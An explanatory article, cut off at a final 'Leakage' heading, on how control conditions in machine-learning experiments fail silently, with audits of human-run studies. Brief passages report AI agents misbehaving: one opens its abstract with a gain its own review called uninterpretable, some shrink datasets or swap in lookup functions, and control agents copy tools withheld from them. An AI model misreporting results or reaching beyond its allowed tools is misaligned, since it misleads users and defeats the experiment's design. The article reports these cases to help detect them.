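# Detecting silently broken control conditions in experiments run by AI agents

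## What is a control condition, and what does it mean for one to break silently?

The control condition in an experiment is what researchers compare the method they are testing against. In a drug trial, it is the placebo group. In a machine-learning study, it is usually a baseline, an existing or simple method run on the same data and evaluated with the same test. The comparison is informative only if the control works as intended. In machine learning, a control can break silently, meaning that it fails while the program finishes normally and prints a plausible number. This matters more in practice now that AI agents run whole experiments, from the plan to the written report, with little human help.

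### A forecasting model that beat a broken network

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind from AutoResearchEval, its collection of recorded research projects by AI agents. The task was to test whether a light, interpretable model could forecast the energy load of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment better than a deep network. Much of the agent's work was careful. It downloaded a real energy dataset and split it strictly in time order, so that the models were trained on earlier data and tested on later data. It also fitted its data scaling on the training period alone, which kept information about the test period out of training. As a baseline, it trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences. It compared this with two generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict by adding up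 one smooth curve per input variable. The smaller GAM had an error 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had reached an R² of only 0.076. R² measures how much better a forecast does than a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that always gives the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The LSTM scored 0.076, so its squared error was 92.4% of the mean forecast's. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical, and at 0.6 the squared error would have been 40% of the mean forecast's.

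So the network had learned next to nothing about the load. Almost any model that learns a building's daily load pattern will beat a near-constant forecast, so the 22.4% margin is compatible with an excellent, mediocre or rather poor GAM. A reader can confidently infer from it only that something went wrong with the LSTM.

In a peer-review section it wrote about its own paper, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. Fei and colleagues say a single line would fix the problem, either by retraining the LSTM or by reporting a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value and which the agent's own review had asked for. That slightly underestimates the work of retraining, since a network that failed to train once may fail again until somebody finds the reason. The persistence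 forecast has almost nothing in it that can break, and it would have given the GAM a working, if modest, baseline to beat.

### Agents, records and silent failures

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the agents in their two case studies were still well short of writing top conference papers, but could manage their own computing hardware and run compute-intensive experiments without human intervention. A person who trains a baseline by hand usually watches the training curve and sees the first scores come in. When an agent does the work, its human user may see only the finished report. Someone who read only the abstract of the load-forecasting paper would see the 22.4% but not the 0.076. To check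 the experiment, the user has to rely on the run records, which are the code, logs, data files and intermediate outputs it leaves behind.

A control is meant to show what would have happened without the new treatment or method. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review with a glossary of experimental terms, explains that if chance alone decides who receives a treatment, researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to some earlier difference between the groups. Most machine-learning comparisons have no participants to randomise, so the experimenter keeps the data, the test and preferably the computing budget the same in both arms and changes only the method. An LSTM that did not train is a poor control because nobody choosing a forecasting system would have used it.

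Some failures are visible, such as the crashes, exceptions, infinite hangs and memory errors listed in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026). These leave a trace that a person or tool can detect. In a silent failure, the program finishes normally and prints plausible output, but the result is wrong. Such failures are hard to catch automatically because no general rule defines correct output, which depends on the data and the purpose of the code. Training curves are also unreliable for detecting them. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in training that runs across many processors, reports that a faulty program may show much the same loss pattern as a correct one.

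*torchtest2* (2026) covers 28 reproduced problem reports from users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Six were questions rather than bugs. Of the 22 real bugs, 13 raised an exception and 9 were silent, though the sample is too small to support a general rate. In one of the silent bugs, the program shuffled the inputs and labels independently, so training examples were paired with other examples' labels, an error that doesn't stop code from running to the end and printing an accuracy.

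"Silent" describes the program's behaviour, so an agent can still notice a silent failure. The agent in the load-forecasting run noticed because it knew roughly what an LSTM should score. Without that knowledge, it could have attributed the R² of 0.076 to a hard dataset.

Faults in controls are especially likely to go unnoticed because developers have less reason to look for them. A bug in the baseline makes the new method look good, so its developer may never look for the cause, as they would if the same bug were in the new method and made it look bad.

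Experimenters have long used controls to test the apparatus itself. A positive control is a test case with a known effect, which a working experiment must detect. For example, *CleanScore* (2026), an audit method for finding benchmark questions that have leaked into a model's training, had to detect a leak that the experimenters had planted. A negative control is a test case with no effect, where a working experiment must find none, such as the question sets that the model in that study had never seen.

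### Splitting a reported gain in two

The damage from a broken control follows from a short piece of algebra. The reported gain is the method's score minus the score that the control actually got. Adding and subtracting the score of a working control gives:

reported gain = (method − working control) + (working control − observed control)

The first bracket is the true gain, the quantity the experiment was meant to measure. The second is the defect in the control. Suppose a new method scores 0.72 and the baseline 0.61, for a reported gain of 0.11. Suppose also that the baseline, properly trained, reaches 0.74. Then

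0.11 = (0.72 − 0.74) + (0.74 − 0.61) = −0.02 + 0.13

and the method is slightly worse than the thing it appeared to beat. The experiment yields only the sum. To separate the two parts one needs the 0.74, which has to come from somewhere other than the faulty run. Usually it is a reference score, the result that a correctly working baseline is known to reach, often from a published source. Even a rough one helps. If all that is known is that a working baseline lands between 0.70 and 0.74, the true gain lies between +0.02 and −0.02, and the claim of 0.11 is gone in either case.

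The load-forecasting result probably follows the same pattern. If the 22.4% is a difference in root-mean-square error, the GAM's R² is about 0.44; if it is a difference in mean squared error, the R² is about 0.28. Both values are far above the LSTM's 0.076 and well below 0.6. This shows that the GAM could easily have lost to a working LSTM, but it doesn't prove that it would have, because 0.6 is only the agent's figure for what is typical and a working LSTM might have done worse on this dataset.

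Human researchers have had this problem too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a language model for its outputs. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below its score in official or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when evaluated correctly. One paper reported that a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard problem set after training with random rewards. The starting model, which was the control, scored about 49% in that paper but 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 15 of the 21 points came from underscoring the control and only about 6 from the training.

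A commenter on the forum version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better test setup might add the same 15 points to every model, including the trained one, which would leave the full gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through one setup, but replied that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. The objection matters because the algebra assumes that the method's score and the working control's score come from the same test, which may not be true of a reference score borrowed from elsewhere. The commenter eventually took the analysis to show that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were false. That reading seems right, since the control is visibly defective but the size of the error can't yet be measured.

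### When the control receives the treatment

A broken control can also make a real effect look smaller or hide it entirely. If some of the treatment reaches the control arm, the observed control does better than an untreated one would, and the second bracket turns negative. Suppose the method scores 0.74, an untreated control would score 0.66, and the contaminated control scores 0.73. The reported gain is then 0.01, the sum of a true gain of 0.08 and a defect of −0.07. In machine learning, this can happen when an experimenter switches off a component to measure its contribution, but the switch has no effect. Both arms then run the same code, so the component appears worthless.

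The best-known case is the American PLCO trial, which randomly assigned more than 76,000 men aged 55 to 74 to either annual prostate cancer screening with the PSA blood test or usual care. According to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* (2026), a review of the evidence, the trial's last report gave 5.5 prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 person-years in the screening group and 5.9 in the control group. The ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), which is compatible with no effect.

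Usual care, however, included a lot of PSA testing. *Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Shoag, Nyame and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly 90% of the men in the control group had been tested, and concludes that the trial was not useful for comparing screening with no screening. A European trial with much less testing among its controls did find a benefit, with an estimated one death prevented over 16 years for every 570 men screened. Later modelling, cited in the 2026 review, suggests that the American data would fit a 27% to 32% reduction in prostate cancer deaths if fewer controls had been tested, though nobody observed that reduction. The PLCO figures still show whether organised annual screening beats the haphazard testing that American men were already getting, but many readers took them as a comparison with no screening.

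### Why more runs do not help

Machine learning researchers usually respond to a doubtful result by repeating the experiment with more random seeds. A seed is the starting value for a program's random number generator, and changing it changes, for instance, a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Averaging over seeds reduces chance variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a broken baseline, because the average settles on the score that the broken baseline produces.

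Suppose that scores in both arms of the earlier example vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.02. With three seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 0.016, so the reported gain of 0.11 is nearly seven standard errors from zero. With thirty seeds per arm, the standard error falls to about 0.005, the gain is 21 standard errors from zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.12. The true difference is −0.02, so running ten times as many seeds has made the experimenter much more certain of a wrong estimate.

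A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that these include assumptions about how the investigators conducted the study, although people tend to remember only the null hypothesis that the method makes no difference. A p-value may be tiny because the null hypothesis is false or because somebody violated the protocol, for example by using a baseline that never trained, and the p-value alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, a large p-value may reflect a contaminated control rather than the absence of an effect. The PLCO investigators found no significant difference in prostate cancer deaths in analyses published after 7, 13, 15 and 17 years of follow-up, but longer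 follow-up could not undo the tests that the control group had already had.

Running more seeds exposes a broken control if the baseline trains properly on some seeds and collapses on others, because anyone who looks at the individual runs will see that the scores vary widely. A baseline trained on shuffled labels fails on every seed, so its scores may agree closely and extra seeds may not reveal the fault.

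## In what ways can a control fail without an error message?

Many faults besides shuffled labels let a program run to the end and print a score. Most leave a trace in the run records, though often not in the loss curve or the final score, where people look first. These faults can inflate the reported gain or hide a real effect.

### A baseline that did not train, or got less tuning

A network can fail to learn because its updates are too small for the computer to store. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. One of the faults it found came from this configuration:

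```
weights:        bfloat16, updated in place
optimizer:      AdamW
learning_rate:  5e-6
```

After a training step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed had not, though the loss looked normal. The weights were stored in bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, here 0.000005. A change that small is rounded away unless the weight is smaller than about 0.002. If the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, about 92% of them are too large to change, which matches the observed figure. The few that can change are presumably enough to bring the loss down. Subtracting an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a late one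 would expose the fault, as would some of the tools that monitor training.

A baseline can also train properly and still get a worse deal than the method:

```
method:    best of 20 learning rates
baseline:  default learning rate, one run
```

Suppose an experiment tries 20 learning rates for the "method" and only the default rate for the baseline, but both arms are the same algorithm. If scores are normally distributed across learning rates with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The "method" then wins by about 0.037 if the default rate is no better than average. The number of runs per arm would reveal the unequal tuning, but a report that gives only the winning configuration leaves it out. Agents sometimes weaken an experiment more crudely. Researchers working with a system called ABE-Ralph found some that shrank datasets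 or swapped in lookup functions.

### A setting that never takes effect

In this program, the control is supposed to run without a memory component:

```
def run(use_memory):
    model = build_model(memory=True)   # should be memory=use_memory
    return evaluate(model)

method  = run(use_memory=True)
control = run(use_memory=False)
```

A control meant to run without memory can fail silently if the program builds its model with the memory anyway. The saved configuration doesn't reveal the failure, because it still records `use_memory=False`. If both arms share a random seed, their scores may agree to the last digit, which should raise suspicion, but with different seeds the scores differ slightly by chance. Detecting the failure therefore requires inspecting the model that the program actually built.

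*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in Keras, the programming interface of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A user stored the learning rate in a variable, passed it to the optimizer and later set the variable to zero. Training should have stopped, but the optimizer kept using the old rate, and a parameter that should have stayed at 0.90 moved to 0.80 and then 0.70. If an experiment had used this approach to freeze its control, the control would have trained along with the method.

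A comparison can also fail because the treatment never runs. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions, for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules players must work out. One version added a gate that let an agent restart a game it had already won and replay it more efficiently. An earlier line in the program rejected every move after a win, so the gate never ran, and three games stayed at their lower scores. After the fix, two of them rose in validation runs, from 84 to 100 and from 92 to 100. Comparing the broken version with one without the gate would have made the gate look useless. Wu found the bug in the event records and notes that no score could have revealed it.

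### Treatment leaking into the control

Wu also tried to measure how much the whole harness contributed, by giving a control group of agents the same model and games but only two basic tools:

```
treatment:  all harness tools
control:    observe.py and act.py only
            (workspace inside the repository that holds the tools)
```

All six control agents found the missing tools on the disk. Three copied them into their workspaces, and the other three wrote small programs that called them in place. Each agent made between 92 and 9,148 recorded calls to harness tools. As in the PLCO trial, the control group had received the treatment. Wu withdrew the already published conclusion that the harness's net advantage was "roughly zero", and the real advantage remains unmeasured. Wu blames the design, which relied on an instruction and the files' location but did nothing to stop the agents from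 reading the files.

### The wrong checkpoint or the wrong data

Two ordinary lines of code can each load the wrong baseline:

```
weights = load("runs/latest.pt")
baseline.load_state_dict(weights, strict=False)
```

If a control loads the newest checkpoint and the method's own run wrote that file, the control becomes a copy of the method and the apparent gain disappears. With `strict=False`, PyTorch skips weights whose names don't match the model. If none match, the baseline keeps its random starting weights and the apparent gain is very large.

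Model weights can also load incorrectly when their names and sizes match. When Wen and colleagues loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a conversion program swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the 32 "expert" sub-networks. The matrices were square, so a check of their dimensions couldn't detect the swap. The first line of the training log showed a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gave 1.48. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.2, the natural logarithm of 200,000, so the damaged model started out worse than random guessing. Its loss then fell, and the run passed the convergence checks because they tested for stability and not for the level of the loss.

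In another case from Tambon and colleagues, a small model had 100% accuracy before its user saved it and 50% after reloading, but the printed loss was zero both times. A classifier with zero loss assigns practically all the probability to the right answer for every example, so it can't be wrong half the time. This suggests a fault in the accuracy calculation, although Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to changed weights. Either way, someone who saved a baseline and evaluated it later would have recorded half its true accuracy.

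Datasets can also fail silently. Wen and colleagues found that one framework's training data for GLM-5.3-Flash excluded the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model never learned to stop. It still trained normally on the rest of each conversation, and the loss fell as usual.

### An exception handler that supplies an answer

Programmers often catch errors so that one bad example doesn't stop a long evaluation:

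```
def answer(question):
    try:
        return parse(model.generate(question))
    except Exception:
        return "A"
```

Suppose a baseline would score 80% on a four-option test, but 30% of its calls fail, perhaps because the prompts are too long for it, and the error handler records "A" for each failed call. That default is right a quarter of the time, so the measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635, which looks like a mediocre model's score. The problem is visible in the file of answers, where nearly half are "A". If the calls fail in the method's arm instead, the same handler hides a real gain.

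There is some evidence that agents are more likely than people to write code that fails silently. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran a self-built scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by humans. It reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file for the AI group and 0.242 for the human group. A typical finding is a function that returns "ok" whether or not it saved the data. The scanner flags suspicious patterns, some of them intentional, so the figures don't show how often the code produces wrong results. Tests often miss this kind of code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 4,882 code changes proposed by five coding agents, found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested part, with miss rates of up to 81% in Python and 86% in Java.

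An agent can also hide an error by working around it, much as an exception handler does. The search program that came with Wu's harness crashed every time an agent called it. The agents wrote their own search programs instead, and the fault remained through five rounds of experiments that still scored high. A test of the harness with and without its search program would have compared agent-written search programs in both arms.

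### Scores at the floor or the ceiling

In Wu's final results, 48 of the 50 combinations of game and model scored 100, the maximum. An earlier version of the harness had already averaged 98.86 with one of the models, so later changes could add at most 1.14 points. Wu puts the variation between runs at roughly 1 to 2 points, so a real improvement at that level would look the same as no improvement. Checking the individual scores as well as the average shows that they cluster at the maximum.

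Floors work the same way if the problems are too hard for both arms, but a floor under the control alone inflates the effect:

```
score = 1 if output == "42" else 0
```

If the scorer accepts only a bare number, a baseline that replies "The answer is 42" gets zero even when 42 is correct. If the method's training teaches it to reply with a bare number, its higher score will look like an improvement in mathematics. Reading a handful of the baseline's outputs is enough to find this fault.

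### A test that passes because nothing happened

```
for request in blocked_requests:
    assert request.status == "denied"
```

A test whose assertions are all inside a loop over a list passes when the list is empty, because the loop never runs. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild existing programs, has a rule that flags such loops when no earlier line checks the list's length. It also flags a test whose only assertion is in an `if` branch with no `else`, since the test passes whenever the condition is false.

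One test in *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark on building the software around coding agents, checks that a file-reading tool refuses to follow a link out of the agent's workspace. The test passes if the outside file's content never appears in what the program sends to the model. A tool that refuses the link will pass, but so will a broken tool that never sends any file content. *Doc2Harness* calls the broken tool's result a vacuous pass.

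An experiment that tests a defence against attacks can fail silently if the attacks don't reach both arms. The defence looks useless if neither arm is attacked, because the undefended control survives too, and it looks perfect if only the control is attacked. Researchers can check for both faults by looking in the records for how many attacks were delivered to each arm.

### Two agents, 65.5 hours and a dozen misleading success signals

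Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, groups more than a dozen defects into a single class, in which a success signal referred to the wrong object. Two agents exposed these defects while testing the apparatus for 65.5 hours, before the main study, in which sixteen agents searched a database of 12,499 porous materials for the best one for storing methane. The study plan excluded the two test agents' results from the analysis.

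RASPA, the simulation program, can exit with status 0, the code for normal completion, after a fatal error in its input. The process did end normally, but it produced no simulation result. In another case, the script that set up the agents' workspaces would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that verification had succeeded. Kim also lists a job-submission module that had never run, and a watchdog, a program meant to detect when an agent has died, that nobody had tried on a live process.

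Kim's response was a standing rule to judge success from the artifact produced. For a simulation, that means replacing the first of these conditions with something like the second:

```
ok = (exit_code == 0)
ok = (the output file exists and holds a result for both pressures)
```

A material's usable capacity is the methane it holds at 65 bar minus what it holds at 5.8 bar, so a file missing either number can't support a conclusion, whatever the exit status. Kim checked whether an agent was alive by measuring its transcript's growth in bytes, because the usual signs of activity, such as file modification times, could look normal even when the session was dead or blocked. Computing time came from the records of completed jobs, after the scheduler's figures were found to understate it by more than a factor of two.

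Kim's rule works because it relies on the output file, which the conclusion rests on, rather than the exit status, which is only indirect evidence that a result exists. The rule doesn't show that the result is right. In the main study, fifteen of the sixteen agents picked the same database entry as the best material, and their simulations of it ran properly and agreed closely. But the entry lacked the real material's negative ions, which left empty space that the simulation filled with methane. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates whether a check ran on the intended artifact from whether it can distinguish good work from bad. Kim's rule helps with the first question.

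### When the fault is in the library

An output file can also be complete but wrong because the library that computed it has a bug. In an early study of this problem, Tambon and colleagues went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs. Wrong calculations made up 29.9% of these, settings that didn't work as expected 20.8%, misleading messages 19.5%, and errors in saving or reloading a model 13%.

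They also graded each bug by the deepest part of the user's program that it affected. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, for example by making a progress bar flood the screen. Level 2 bugs give wrong information about a model that works correctly. Level 3 bugs impair the model's operation, for instance through a wrong learning rate or slow running, with little or no change in its output. Level 4 bugs make the results wrong. In a survey of 103 developers, 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that cause a crash or hang.

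Level 2 bugs are more serious in an experiment than their level suggests, because the comparison rests on the reported numbers. One such bug made Keras average the loss over batches without accounting for a smaller last batch. With three examples split into batches of two and one, and mean losses of 10 and 9, Keras reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. Two arms with different batch sizes could therefore report different losses for identical predictions.

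The 77 bugs had all been noticed, reproduced and fixed, so the study can't show how many others went unnoticed. Newer software also has silent bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong output from torch.compile, which speeds up PyTorch models, accounted for 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over a year, almost as many as its crashes. Five existing testing techniques together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning. Developers spent months on wrong explanations. Anyone who used Gemma 3 as a baseline with that version of vLLM would have had a badly weakened control.

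The lack of a general rule for correct output limits testing for silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* sorts these bugs into nine types and finds a general test for only one, wrong gradients. For three other types, one can run the same code in two ways, such as on a CPU and a GPU, and compare the results, but this catches only numerical discrepancies. The remaining five need a test written for each case. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96% of the 31 silent bugs that the study's tool found in PyTorch, since faulty logic can give the same wrong answer on both.

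The best substitute for an error message so far is comparison with a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. Checks that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32, while checks on whole training runs were the first to find only one. This approach requires a reference, and Wen and colleagues had no independent implementation of one recently released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their system could not determine whether its layers were correct.

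Many of these faults can push a comparison either way, depending on which arm they affect:

| Mechanism | Trace in the run records | Effect on the reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline did not train | Weights barely differ between checkpoints | Inflates |
| Baseline got less tuning | Fewer runs in the control arm | Inflates |
| Setting never applied | Identical scores with the same seed; the model built doesn't match the configuration | Hides |
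| Treatment leaked into the control | Calls to the treatment's tools in the control's logs | Hides |
| Wrong checkpoint or data | Implausible first loss; unexpected file path | Inflates if the control is damaged, hides if it is a copy of the method |
| Exception handler supplied output | Too many copies of the default answer | Inflates if it fires in the control, hides if in the method |
| Metric at its floor or ceiling | Scores piled up at the limit | Hides; inflates if only the control is at the floor |
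| Tested event never happened | Event count of zero | Hides if neither arm was tested, inflates if only the control was |
| Library bug | Mismatch with an independent reference | Either |

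## What did audits of machine learning find when humans ran the experiments?

Human researchers published comparisons with poor baselines long before agents ran experiments. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) cites a 2009 analysis of document search which concluded that the field's many reported improvements "don't add up". Since then, auditors in several fields have rerun published experiments with better baselines, and many of the reported gains have shrunk or disappeared.

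Auditors often call any baseline that is too easy to beat "weak", but the word covers three faults. Researchers may make a weak choice, such as an old method when a better one exists. They may undertune the baseline by running a reasonable method with poor settings. Or the baseline may be defective because of a bug in its code or data. Undertuned and defective baselines are broken controls in the strict sense, since they score below what the same method can reach. A weak choice produces a correct score, but beating it proves little. An expert can often spot a weak choice by reading the paper, while undertuning and bugs may be detectable only by checking the code or rerunning the experiment.

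### How retuning reversed a ranking

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether newer network designs really predicted text better than the LSTM. Papers in this field compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

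On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, a 2014 LSTM with 24 million parameters had a published perplexity of 78.4, and an improved LSTM from 2016 reached 69.0. Two newer designs did better, the recurrent highway network at 65.4 and NAS, a design found by automated search, at 64.0.

Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same budget of parameters and let an automatic tuner choose the settings. These included the learning rate, the weight decay and several dropout rates, which control how much of the network is randomly switched off during training. The LSTM went from last place to first:

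| Design | Published perplexity | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The auditors retrained their best models with new seeds to find out how much of the difference in scores could be luck, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the highway network is well above that. Its lead of 1.4 over NAS is less conclusive, because the auditors tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, practically the same as NAS.

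Tuning explains only part of the drop from 78.4 to 58.3. The 2014 model lacked two later techniques, and removing either of them from the retuned LSTM raised its perplexity by about 5 or 6 points. But the 2016 model already had both, and the retuned LSTM beat it by 10.7 points with slightly fewer parameters.

The evidence from a second text collection, Wikitext-2, is cleaner. The auditors first ran a one-layer LSTM with the settings that had worked best on the Penn Treebank, as earlier papers had done, and got a perplexity of 76.3. Tuning the same design on Wikitext-2 itself improved this to 65.9. Comparing a competing model against the baseline with borrowed settings would therefore have overstated the competitor's advantage by about 10 points.

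The reversal did not hold on Enwik8, a character-prediction dataset. The larger LSTM and highway network tied there, and neither matched the highway network's published score. The auditors had trained for only about a tenth as long as the original researchers. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had tuned their own design harder than its rivals. That would be hard to avoid, since developing a method involves running it repeatedly.

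Tuning on this scale takes a lot of compute. The automatic tuner needed about 1,500 training runs for a single model. Melis and colleagues estimate that a simple grid search would have taken nearly 8,000, but that is too low, because five values for each of six settings make 15,625 combinations.

### A faulty baseline that other papers copied

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Papers often reported that their method more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to one paper from 2016.

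That paper's code trained the contrastive baseline on only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, so the baseline would have seen 16 of them, or about 3%. The code also set the margin for the triplet loss, another classic method, to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. The margin is how much farther away a different image must be than a similar one. The sampling is an implementation defect and the margin is bad tuning, so both kinds of broken control can occur in the same program. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves, so one group's error carried over into comparisons across the field.

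Musgrave and colleagues then tested 14 methods with the same network and image processing, tuned each on data separate from the test set, and averaged ten final runs. On a dataset of bird photographs, the 2006 method had the highest accuracy in the main test, at 68.1%, and several newer methods were less than a point behind. The 2006 method trailed the best newer method by 3.7 points on car photographs and 3.1 on product photographs. So there had been some progress, but accuracy had not come close to doubling.

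Broken baselines were only one reason for the inflated claims. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network already scored 48.7% on the bird dataset, while the competitors' network scored 41.1%. Most papers also picked their best model by its score on the test set.

### Three versions of one baseline

In reinforcement learning, the same algorithm can be a strong or a weak baseline depending on whose code a researcher uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO, a common baseline, using the same settings and five seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would have looked worse than the first implementation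 but better than the other two.

The implementation with the lowest score on HalfCheetah had the highest on Hopper, a similar task with a one-legged robot, so none of the three was simply the broken one. Henderson and colleagues attribute the gaps to implementation details that papers often leave out. Settings that suit one implementation may also be poor for another, so researchers cannot tell an undertuned baseline from a defective one unless they tune each implementation separately. Settings can have a large effect, as when PPO, another standard algorithm, scored 2,790 on Hopper with its default network and 61 with a larger one.

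The same study ran TRPO ten times with identical settings apart from the random seed, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' learning curves that was due to chance alone. Using more seeds would fix this problem, but it would not remove the gaps between the three implementations. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, as well as their own, used five seeds or fewer.

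### Simple recommenders against neural networks

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending products, films or articles, published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with the original code and data. They then added simple methods for comparison, such as recommending the most popular items to everyone or items similar to those a user already liked. An automatic search tried 35 settings for each simple method that had settings to tune.

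Six of the seven neural methods often lost to these simple ones. The seventh clearly beat them, but roughly tied with a well-tuned linear model from 2011 on the measure the auditors had optimised both for. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

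The faults differed from paper to paper. One paper chose its baselines poorly, leaving out the popularity list, which put a correct item in its top five 54% of the time on one dataset, against 42% for the neural method. Another took the settings for two of its baselines from earlier work without tuning them for its own data. In a third, the test data was at fault. On the paper's published data split, the neural method beat the best simple method by 50% on one measure, but the test set contained far more of the popular items than a random split would. When the auditors made random splits, the neural method did slightly worse than the popularity list.

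The audit tuned the simple methods but mostly ran the neural ones with their published settings, which could have put the neural methods at a disadvantage. The auditors reply that the original researchers had chosen those settings for the same data and code. That seems a good defence where the researchers did tune their own method, as they had every reason to do. In the case with the odd data split, the original paper gave only one set of settings, and the auditors searched for better ones themselves.

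Weak baselines can also spread to later papers. One of the seven methods, NeuMF, became a standard baseline for later neural recommenders, although simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model beat it on the other. A new method that improves on NeuMF may therefore still be worse than a decades-old technique.

### Fluid equations and a rate of weak baselines

Most of these audits started from a few well-known methods, so they can't show how common the problem is. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) instead tried to find every paper that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical solver for equations from fluid mechanics. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the standard solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

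McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The first requires a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run faster if its user accepts a coarser answer, so timing a very precise run against a rough neural approximation makes the solver look slower than it needs to be. The second rule requires an efficient solver for the equation in question. Breaking the first rule resembles undertuning, because the solver could run faster with different settings. Most violations of the second rule come from choosing a weak solver, though a few come from a slow implementation.

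In the review's table of all 76 papers, 35 (46%) clearly broke only the first rule, and 25 (33%) broke the second, some of them along with the first. On this reading, somewhat more than half of the "weak baselines" were broken controls in the strict sense.

The auditors also reran ten of the papers with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most-cited paper had reported a neural solver up to 1,000 times faster than the standard one. Against the stronger baseline, it was still 7 times faster.

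The 79% applies only to published wins. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 randomly sampled papers on a neural technique that experts know to be slower than standard solvers. Of the 76 papers, 80% reported relative speed or compute use in the abstract, compared with only 8% of the sample. A broken control makes a win more likely, so if researchers publish wins and leave out losses, broken controls will be more common in published experiments than in experiments overall.

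### Leakage

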